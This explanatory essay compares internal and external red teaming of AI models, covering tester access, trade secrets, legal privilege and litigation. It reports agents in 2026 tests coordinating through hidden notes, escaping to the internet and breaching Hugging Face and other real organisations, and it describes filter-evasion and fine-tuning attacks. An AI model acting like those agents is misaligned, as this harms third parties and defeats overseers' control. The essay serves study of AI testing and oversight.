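# Internal and external red teaming of AI systems, and how confidential information shapes the rules for it

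## What is red teaming of an AI system, and what makes it internal or external?

Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by acting as someone who wants to break or misuse it. In AI, the system is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that writes answers, computer code or plans on request. The red team are the people, often aided by other models, who try to make it do something harmful, such as explain how to grow a pathogen or break into a computer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do this before they release a model, and they report some of the results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. They use their own staff for part of the work and outsiders for the rest. This division matters because the developer (the company that trains the model) has much of the information a good tester would want and commercial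 reasons to keep it confidential, while the public has more reason to believe testers whom the developer does not control.

Researchers and companies still tend to quote the definition of AI red teaming in an order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often with the developer taking part. According to the order, dedicated teams usually do the work, looking for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, and potential for misuse. AGORA, a public database of AI policy, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as defunct. The definition doesn't specify whether the testers should work for the developer or for another organisation.

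### From war games to computer security

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in the term to Kriegsspiel, a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Defense Department set up formal red teams, the CIA created a unit named Red Cell, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. The idea had already reached computer security, where from the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would and point out what needed repair.

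In most of these cases the red team belonged to the organisation, or worked with its permission, and had orders to contradict it. Access to the organisation matters because testers who don't know how people use a system will look in the wrong places, and only someone with clearance can attack a classified network on purpose and report back. But a team that shares the planners' loyalties is likely to share their blind spots, which is why it needs orders to disagree. After its analysts misread the signs before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit named *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to dispute prevailing assumptions.

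AI companies face the same dilemma. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that an internal team will probably never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while an external team might well recommend it but often has no power to make it happen. They suggest mixing the two and requiring disclosure of the team's recommendations. Their argument is a judgement based on a handful of cases, not a measured result, but it fits the older history.

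Specialists still disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, consider emulating a realistic adversary its defining feature. They want AI testers to adopt practices from computer security, such as rules of engagement that set out beforehand what testers may attack and how. Majumdar and colleagues think this is too narrow. They see red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should start before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. The choice affects who can do the work, because a skilled attacker can come from inside or outside the organization, but outsiders are rarely present when a product is conceived to question it.

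### What AI developers have meant by the term

Feffer and colleagues found no agreed meaning of "red teaming" across six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, plus an open event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stay with whatever kind of attack worked quickly, whereas two of the developers mentioned testing that lasted six or seven months. In some exercises a language model wrote the attacks. Among the papers, 20 described testing by hand, 42 described testing by people with help from AI, 14 described automated searches that alter a prompt until it causes a failure,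 and 28 described attacks on a particular part of the system, such as its training data.

Developers also varied in what they disclosed. They published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from one exercise, whereas testers working on national security withheld their findings as too sensitive. Testers found problematic behaviour in every exercise, and none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

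These cases all date from 2023 or earlier, so the survey by Feffer and colleagues describes past practice, and it covers only what companies had chosen to disclose. They concluded that red teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that offering it as the answer to every safety concern verges on "security theater". In 2025, Sinha and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and found none that reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and the system's owner would normally agree on the scope of the work.

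### How it differs from a benchmark and from an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It gives every model the same test, but it covers only failures that somebody has already thought of. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI systems, observes that many serious risks come to light in other ways, including red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found the model would sometimes reply in an imitation of the user's own voice. It is hard to imagine a benchmark that would have tested for that. Once testers have documented such a failure, though, the developer can turn their prompts into an automated test and run it on every later model. OpenAI relies on human testers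 most where no trustworthy benchmark exists yet.

An audit covers more than red teaming does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are true or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or check who can copy the model. A red team's findings can serve as evidence in an audit, but a red team that fails to break a model has not certified anything about the company. Treating red teaming as an audit can also make the red teaming less effective, because staff who think someone is grading them have a reason to keep quiet. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the security writers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is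 not an audit", and that treating it as one may reduce what people share about possible vulnerabilities.

### Five questions inside one word

Evaluators often classify testing by how independent the tester is from the developer. The developer does first-party testing, a contractor does second-party testing, and an independent body does third-party testing. Longpre and colleagues place these on a spectrum of independence, and argue that third-party testing involves a wider range of people and expertise, is free from conflicts of interest, and allows a quicker response to new problems.

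The meanings of these labels vary between documents. Ahmad and colleagues count any testing by people outside the company as external, "sometimes in collaboration" with it, so the term covers both hired contractors and critics who test without an invitation. Brundage and colleagues call auditors third-party even when the audited company pays them, though they urge the industry to find alternatives to that arrangement. On the spectrum that Longpre and colleagues use, an auditing firm paid this way would count as second-party.

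The labels "internal" and "external" combine five questions that can have different answers: who employs the testers, who pays them, who chooses what they test, who grants them access, and who controls what they publish. The crowdworkers who attacked an early version of Claude were external only in that Anthropic did not employ them. Anthropic paid them, set the task, supplied the model and released the data. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work within the company alongside its staff. They have close to an employee's access but a different employer.

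The developer usually makes the first choice of what to test, even when the testers come from elsewhere. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, internal teams generally make this choice because they have seen the early results and know how the company built the model. Outside experts then narrow the list or add to it. Internal teams also do the testing that intellectual property or legal concerns make impractical for outsiders. If other companies do the same, outsiders are least likely to test the subjects closest to a developer's trade secrets.

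Whether an outside tester's findings are published depends largely on the tester's contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically share non-public material with outsiders under individually negotiated terms that the public rarely gets to read, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. One common contract is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids a tester from revealing specified information.

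### What access can include

Access limits what any of these testers can find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Someone testing a released product has little more than this. The product's filters may hide what the underlying model could do, limits on the number of queries may leave too few trials for a sound statistical result, and any danger the tester finds is already in a product on the market. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, for instance by retraining the model towards a goal the tester chooses. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy, because the tester can work on site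 or through an interface to the developer's servers. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives a partial view of the model's internal workings. A tester might see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word, or train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing the rest.

Some of the most useful things a tester can ask for do not fit neatly on that scale:

- **A version without safeguards.** The developer supplies a model that it never trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the filters around the ordinary one. When a model gives no answer to a question about pathogens, this helps the tester tell ignorance from refusal.
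- **The chain of thought.** This is the text in which a model reasons before it answers, which developers often hide from users. It can reveal dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer, or suggest that a poor performance was not the model's best.
- **Checkpoints.** These are saved copies of the model from different points in its training, which let a tester follow how an ability or a bad habit developed.

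Charnock and colleagues class all of these as black-box access, since the tester still only types inputs and reads outputs. But Brundage and colleagues class access to the chain of thought as grey-box. So readers can't tell from the phrase "black-box access" whether outside testers saw the model's reasoning.

Access to documents and staff is separate from access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list information about the training data, the settings the product runs with, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add records of how the company makes safety decisions, and interviews with the people who make them. Time is often the scarcest resource. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European Union's code of practice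 for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Even a government may have to ask the developer for access to a model. In June 2026, CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that a revised US executive order kept a largely voluntary framework for testing new models before release. The table below answers the five questions for five generic arrangements. Its entries are typical, and a particular contract or law can change any of them. The developer appears in every row of the access column. Ordinary users are the only outsiders who get access without negotiating, and they get the least.

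| Arrangement | Who employs the testers? | Who pays? | Who chooses what is tested? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, up to white-box | Developer |
| Contracted experts under an NDA | Themselves or a specialist firm | Developer | Developer first, then the experts | Developer, as the contract sets out | Developer, through the NDA |
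| Unpaid nonprofit | The nonprofit | Its donors | The nonprofit, as far as its access allows | Developer, by agreement | The nonprofit, within the terms of the agreement |
| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | The institute, often after talks with the developer | Developer, voluntarily unless a law compels it | The institute, within its agreement and official secrecy rules |
| User with an ordinary account | Nobody, or an unrelated employer | The user | The user, within the terms of service | Developer, on the same terms as for any customer | The user, at some risk of legal action or a closed account |

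## What do testers need that only the developer can give them?

Outside testers need the developer's help to get things such as the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves), the training logs, and access to the staff who trained it. This is the best reason to test inside the company. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made an early version of this argument in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, observing that AI systems differ widely in their properties and risks, so a company that can afford a red team benefits from having one that knows its own system. But they also thought that people who had not built a system might find it easier to think like its attacker, and that few developers at the time had staff skilled in the relevant kinds of attack.

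They suggested experimenting with a community of red teamers from different organisations. Its members would learn about weaknesses that many systems share, and small companies could draw on skills they couldn't afford alone. They warned that everyone might use the same methods and miss the same flaws. They left open how the group would handle proprietary information. They noted that companies in a field as competitive as self-driving cars would gain a lot from pooling their knowledge but would also have strong reasons to keep it to themselves.

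### What each kind of access lets a tester find out

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to find out what it can do, because a model may refuse to answer even when it knows the answer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company runs some cybersecurity tests without its classifiers, the filter programs that stop the public product from pursuing high-risk requests, to estimate the most the model could do. In the 2026 tests that Anthropic later investigated, the models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. They had still gone through safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic uses for some other tests.

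A model can also be too early in its training to test well. Ahmad and colleagues point out that before a developer has trained a model to be useful, it is harder to work with and generally doesn't show everything it could do. Testing it then can therefore understate the danger. Such versions don't always exist, and engineers may have to build one specially.

To test whether a safeguard would survive a determined attacker, a tester needs the model's parameters, or at least some way to change them. The usual way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. An attacker could do the same to a published or stolen model, or to one that customers can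 fine-tune through a paid service. With the parameters, a tester can also calculate which small changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. A tester who can examine the model and its filters separately can learn which of them stopped an attack.

Establishing why a model did something is harder. A tester with an ordinary account can ask it, but Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. The chain of thought is probably better evidence because the model produces it before acting, but it is still only generated text and may leave things out.

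Training records go back further still. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's records showed that the events leading to the break-in began in May, when some agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) couldn't reach files they needed during training and started leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. The research model behind most of the break-in was trained while agents were doing this. The timing doesn't prove that it picked up the habit then, but nobody outside OpenAI could have raised the possibility.

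Checkpoints could help settle it. A tester could give the same impossible task to versions of the model from before and after May and see when the behaviour first appeared. If an early version behaved well, the tester would still have to be careful. Ahmad and colleagues say that responses from early snapshots may not be representative.

The developer's logs can also show that a feared failure has already happened. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, it found six runs, across three incidents, in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Two of those organisations had not noticed, PBS reported, so without the logs the incidents might never have been discovered. But the earliest incident dated from April, according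 to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic only began its review on July 23, so it had held evidence of it for about three months without recognising it.

Ordinary code and documents matter too, mostly because they save time. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding the right settings for fine-tuning a model. An outside team with less than a week is unlikely to be able to repeat that work. Outsiders who can read the developer's test results can also spend their few days on something the developer hasn't tried.

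### Testing a model while it is still changing

Developers often keep changing a model up to and after its release, so any single round of testing goes out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a finding about an early version may be of no use once the developer has improved the model or added safeguards. An internal team can run the test again. For its image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more prompts like those red teamers had written, then checked automatically that the system either refused the ones that broke its policies or reworded them enough to be acceptable.

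Only the developer can repair the model, and a tester in close contact with its engineers can check the repair soon after finding the problem. Red teamers working on DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit images past the filters with "visual synonyms", words for things that look alike, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system. Those red teamers were outsiders, so testers don't have to be employees for a repair to be fast. Anthropic likewise says that working closely with American and British government testers improved its security. But outsiders can only retest a model before release if the developer gives them the repaired version, which testing doesn't in itself oblige it to do.

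### How much difference access makes

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made a general case for giving outside evaluators deeper access to AI models. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of closed models had only black-box access and a little documentation. The paper is a survey and an argument, not an experiment. It argues mainly that testers can prove a failure exists by finding a prompt that causes it, but can't rule failures out because they can't try every prompt. Looking inside the model might give better grounds for confidence.

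Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose some users tell the model they are conservative and others that they are liberal, and a tester finds that nothing in its internal activity distinguishes the two groups. That would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to their politics than any number of conversations in which it happened not to. But outsiders can sometimes get part of the benefit of white-box access without asking for it. Casper and colleagues mention that researchers found several of the most effective attacks then known against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on a different model, whose parameters were public, and the attacks carried over.

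In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that change only the prompt with attacks that alter the model itself. They took a small version of Llama 3, a model whose parameters Meta publishes, and used eight methods to make it "unlearn" biology that could help someone do harm. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 altered models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five prompt attacks and six attacks on the model itself, such as fine-tuning it or disturbing its internal signals.

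On a multiple-choice test of the hazardous biology, the original model scored 70%. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, about what guessing would give, and left the model's other abilities largely intact. The best prompt attack on the resulting model raised the score only to 28%, but the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 66%. A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that the model no longer had the knowledge.

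The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. Fine-tuning never took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. One unlearning method mostly resisted the fine-tuning attacks, but it impaired the model's fluency, so few people would want to use it.

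These results apply most directly to models that people can download, steal or fine-tune. When a model stays on the company's servers, an attack that alters it gives a deliberately cautious estimate of what users might achieve with prompts, and that estimate may overstate the risk. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. Results from altering a model improved their predictions of how badly the worst prompt attack would turn out only modestly, raising the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models descend from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against attacks that alter a model, and *TamperBench* (2026) offers a standard set of attacks for testing them.

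People outside Meta could run this experiment because Meta had published the parameters. Meta had the same access earlier, but Che and colleagues note that its reported red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include attacks of this kind. The experiment therefore supports giving testers deep access, but gives little reason to leave the testing to employees.

More access helps with some questions more than others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three things at once: how far into a model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could use to analyse the results. The program was a small neural network trained to do the audit. The audited models work in stages called layers, and each further level of access let the program read one more layer, starting with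 the one nearest the output. The study covered three tasks, and scores for the second and third run from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's program was large enough |
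| Detect a developer who passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Score stayed at about 0.50 with final answers only; the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last layer 0.06 and the first layer 0.05 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
| Tell a language model's lies from its honest replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added about 0.17 without access to layers and 0.06 with it |

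The first result makes sense, because unequal treatment is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which anyone can collect. In detecting lies, an auditor with 100 conversations and a view of one layer scored slightly higher (0.92) than one with 3,000 conversations and no view inside the model (0.90). With one layer and 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.98. This is encouraging for developers with secrets to protect, because nearly all the benefit came from a small part of the model's internal activity.

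The experiment is less encouraging about catching unfamiliar kinds of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested their detectors on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind, more access made detection worse. The training examples came from models instructed to deceive, so the detectors may have partly learned to spot traces of the instruction. The experiment also provides little evidence about red teaming itself, because a red team changes its plan as it learns, while the detectors worked through a fixed set of examples.

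Goyal and colleagues also didn't test access to parameters or training data. As evidence on that, they cite an auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in which a team with access to both discovered an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model, and a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

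*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and that this access has its own advantages. It works for any kind of model, and the results apply to the system as people will use it, unlike results from a version without safeguards. The best kind of access therefore depends on the claim a tester wants to check. A developer who says that a finished product refuses dangerous requests should expect someone to test that product.

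### Whether testing is safer inside the company

Some of the most revealing tests are dangerous to run because they involve a capable model without its usual safeguards. A developer can argue that these tests should be run on its own network, where it controls the connections and doesn't have to coordinate with a second organisation.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 seems to support this. Anthropic was working with Irregular, an outside security firm, on exercises in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. As Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the test environment connected to the internet, and three of Anthropic's models compromised systems belonging to three real organisations. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity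 tests on July 23, the day its review found the first signs of the problem.

The halt to in-house testing was brief, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that by August 31 Anthropic had allowed them to resume and was planning new rules for third-party testers. The company may have seen outside testing as the greater risk or only as slower to fix, but either way outsiders temporarily could not check how well its unreleased models could hack.

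The Hugging Face break-in, though, happened during an internal OpenAI test on the company's own infrastructure, and its staff had several warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert; the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared software store. OpenAI took the store offline, spent two days on repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents got onto the internet by another route.

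The models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI itself detected anything suspicious. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response, and that its incident leaders had not understood how significant the messages were. Anthropic's failure began with a misunderstanding between two organisations, but information evidently gets lost within a single company too. OpenAI also asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

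Government testers have had trouble too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and it found no real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

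These are too few cases to tell which setting is safer. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures by AI companies in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. All six of the runs that Anthropic identified took place in Irregular's environment, but comparing its record with Anthropic's own would require knowing how many of the 141,006 runs took place there. In every case the testers had turned off safeguards to get a realistic result, so preventing harm depended on the surrounding environment and the people watching it. The host of a test like this, whether it is the developer or an outside firm, has to make sure that the limits on the model's connections work and give somebody the authority to stop the run when it looks odd.

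### What insiders lack

Full access doesn't ensure that testers will think of the right tests. Anthropic had full access to its models when it tested them before release, but it wrote afterwards that its auditing gave no warning of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intends) as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added direct tests for such misalignment, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution.

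OpenAI has used outside red teamers for its major releases since DALL-E 2 in 2022, and one reason it gives is specialist knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues mention law, medicine and regional politics, and describe how scientists tested whether the o1 models could plan biology experiments. The expertise OpenAI looks for changes with each release. For GPT-4 it gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power, while for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. A company could hire some of these specialists permanently, but employing all of them would be expensive when it needs each for only a few weeks. Ahmad and colleagues also expect that, as models improve, people will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. That would make outside specialists more valuable, or at least harder to replace.

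Internal teams can also lack a wide range of languages and backgrounds. OpenAI says that the best mix of testers may vary by location, language, age, gender, education and profession. The testers of GPT-4o's speech feature had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their data to build tests of how well the model served different speakers. A team drawn from one company's offices would have struggled to match that range.

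OpenAI picked these examples itself. They are good evidence that outsiders contributed something, but they don't show how often OpenAI's own staff would have found the same problems. The company also says that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, which is a reason to trust their findings but not to expect more findings.

Internal teams find it hardest to get distance from their own assumptions. When OpenAI's staff traced the strange activity of June 27 to a cybersecurity test, they may have found it less alarming because such tests require breaking into things. Somebody who had never watched one might have been more worried, though this is a guess. Outsiders can also disagree with the company about what counts as harm. Ahmad and colleagues accept that expectations differ, and say that some exercises deliberately explore behaviour that no existing policy covers.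 In one case, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt a message that another could read.

Deciding how much to tell outside testers at the start is tricky. Casper and colleagues want testers to see the company's own test results so that they can look elsewhere, but testers who read those results first may also adopt the company's view of where the dangers lie. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives its red teamers open-ended instructions and lets them test the model as they choose.

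## What do developers keep confidential, and for what reasons?

Developers will show selected outsiders much of what they hide from everyone else. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would give four outside evaluators access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The useful questions about each kind of confidential information are whether telling a tester would cause harm or only telling the public would, who would be harmed, and how long the information stays sensitive.

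### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors don't have it. An AI developer's most valuable trade secrets are probably its models' parameters and architecture (the arrangement of a model's parts), its training data and its training methods. A competitor with the parameters could run the model without paying to train it, and one that knew the training methods could train a similar model for less.

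Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The law allows competitors to work the secret out independently or by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works), so a trade secret loses its value as rivals catch up. The parameters of one model may be valuable for only a year or so, until competitors offer something better. A training method can stay valuable for longer, because the developer can use it on each new model until somebody else thinks of it.

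A developer can share a trade secret with an outside tester without losing legal protection for it, as long as the tester is obliged to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that an owner loses this protection by telling people who have no such obligation. An NDA creates that obligation. It also helps to show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and federal law treats disclosure by someone who owed a duty of secrecy as misappropriation. Developers therefore have a legal reason to insist on an NDA even with testers they trust.

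Sharing a trade secret with a tester does harm only if the tester leaks or uses it. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside them might take proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators can't forget what they have read when they change jobs. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, treats facts that an employee has only memorised as potential trade secrets, but it is presumably hard to prove that someone used a remembered idea.

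Trade secrecy doesn't always prevail over the public's interest in safety. Monsanto gave its data to the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell pesticides, and argued that the government would be taking its property if it released them. The Supreme Court held that the government would have to compensate Monsanto for releasing trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep them confidential. Monsanto had no claim over the data it submitted after 1978, because by then the law told applicants that the agency could release much of their health and safety data, and Monsanto applied anyway. A legislature can therefore require companies to disclose safety data as a condition of selling a product, provided that they know the conditions when they submit the data and the conditions serve a legitimate public purpose.

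Companies often claim trade secrecy for far more than formulas and methods. In *The Public History of Trade Secrets*, Kapczynski (2022) describes how Google claimed it for a data centre's water and energy use, and how airbag manufacturers claimed it for the performance of their airbags, as distinct from how they were made. The airbag manufacturers lost in court, but Kapczynski thinks such claims are almost impossible to reject outright, because disproving one takes facts about the business that outsiders rarely have. She advocates disclosure and has gone to court for drug-trial data, so she is unlikely to have chosen cases that make companies look good.

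The airbag case is the closest to AI testing, since a red team's results usually describe how well a system performs and only sometimes how the developer built it. It is not a firm precedent, though, because the dispute was about what a regulator could release to the public, and Kapczynski notes that influential courts use a narrower definition of a trade secret for freedom-of-information requests than the one companies can rely on elsewhere.

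### Secrets that protect other people

Developers keep some information confidential because disclosing it would be dangerous, whether or not it has commercial value. An attacker who knows how a developer isolates its test machines, or what its filters look for, can plan around these defenses, and may harm customers or people with no connection to the developer. A model's parameters are confidential for this reason as well as being trade secrets, because someone who stole them could fine-tune away the safeguards.

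Telling a tester about a company's security adds one more person and one more computer from which the details could leak. Companies already accept that risk elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues point out that they routinely share sensitive information with penetration testers, whom they hire to break into their networks. A specific weakness usually stops being sensitive soon after the company repairs it. Hugging Face has published an account of the break-in by OpenAI's agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the account identifies two flaws in the software that processed Hugging Face's datasets. One exposed files containing credentials, and the other allowed an intruder to run its own code. The general design of a company's defences stays useful to attackers for longer, because few companies rebuild them from scratch.

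Hazardous findings stay sensitive the longest. If a red team gets a model to write a workable plan for growing a dangerous pathogen, the developer can train the model not to do it again, but the plan will still work. The testers already have the transcript, so the main risk is that they pass it on. That risk is a good reason to withhold the plan, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the model produced it.

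Showing users' personal data to a tester can itself harm those users. People discuss their health, marriages and legal troubles with chatbots, and most of them haven't agreed to let an outside evaluator read the conversation. An NDA makes the information less likely to spread further, but the evaluator has still read it. Removing names helps, but the details of a long conversation can still identify someone and may embarrass them for life. Testers can often avoid the problem by inventing conversations, but they need real ones to measure how often a failure has happened to users.

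### Records that an opponent could use in court

A red team's written record of a flaw is evidence that the developer knew about it. If the flaw later hurts somebody, their lawyer can ask why the company released the model anyway. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accused the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings" about ChatGPT. That month, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general also sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The subpoena covered sycophancy and the handling of health data, among other subjects, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

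Such records would hurt the developer itself, and they remain a risk even after a new release, until it is too late for anyone to sue. Telling an outside tester isn't harmful in itself, but it creates another witness and another set of files that a court could demand. A developer worried about lawsuits may also decide not to write the report at all.

#### Testing through lawyers

Some companies reduce the risk by putting lawyers in charge of the red teaming. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of a lawsuit if they were made to get or give legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke expected the privilege to cover AI red teaming if lawyers directed the testing in order to give legal advice and the company handled the results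 carefully. They wrote while President Biden's 2023 order was still in force, and no court had then ruled directly on the question.

Most courts decide whether the privilege applies by looking at the primary purpose of a communication. If lawyers have a red team test a hiring tool for illegal discrimination so that they can give legal advice, the privilege will probably cover the results. It is unlikely to cover an ordinary check of a model's performance, even if a lawyer attends. Eichen and colleagues recommend following the example of Target, a retailer that ran two investigations after thieves stole its customers' data. One served the business. Outside lawyers directed the other so that they could give legal advice, and the court accepted that this second investigation was privileged. An AI developer could likewise run two red teams, preferably with different staff and outside contractors.

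The company can then lose the privilege by sharing the results with outsiders, including regulators, or too widely among its own staff. Sharing even a summary may oblige it to hand over related documents. Eichen and colleagues therefore consider it safest to tell regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible, and to share the findings only with employees who need them to deal with the legal risk.

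That may be sound legal advice, but it defeats much of the purpose of red teaming. Engineers working on the next model might never learn what went wrong with the last one, and other developers almost certainly wouldn't. The company also has to pay two teams to do some of the same work. The protection is only partial, because the privilege covers the report and not the facts in it. An opposing lawyer can still question employees under oath about what the model can do, even if they learned it from the privileged report.

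#### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, and the suit appears to rely very little on internal test records. The state had served a subpoena around the start of October, which it announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which is the kind of claim that internal records could confirm or refute.

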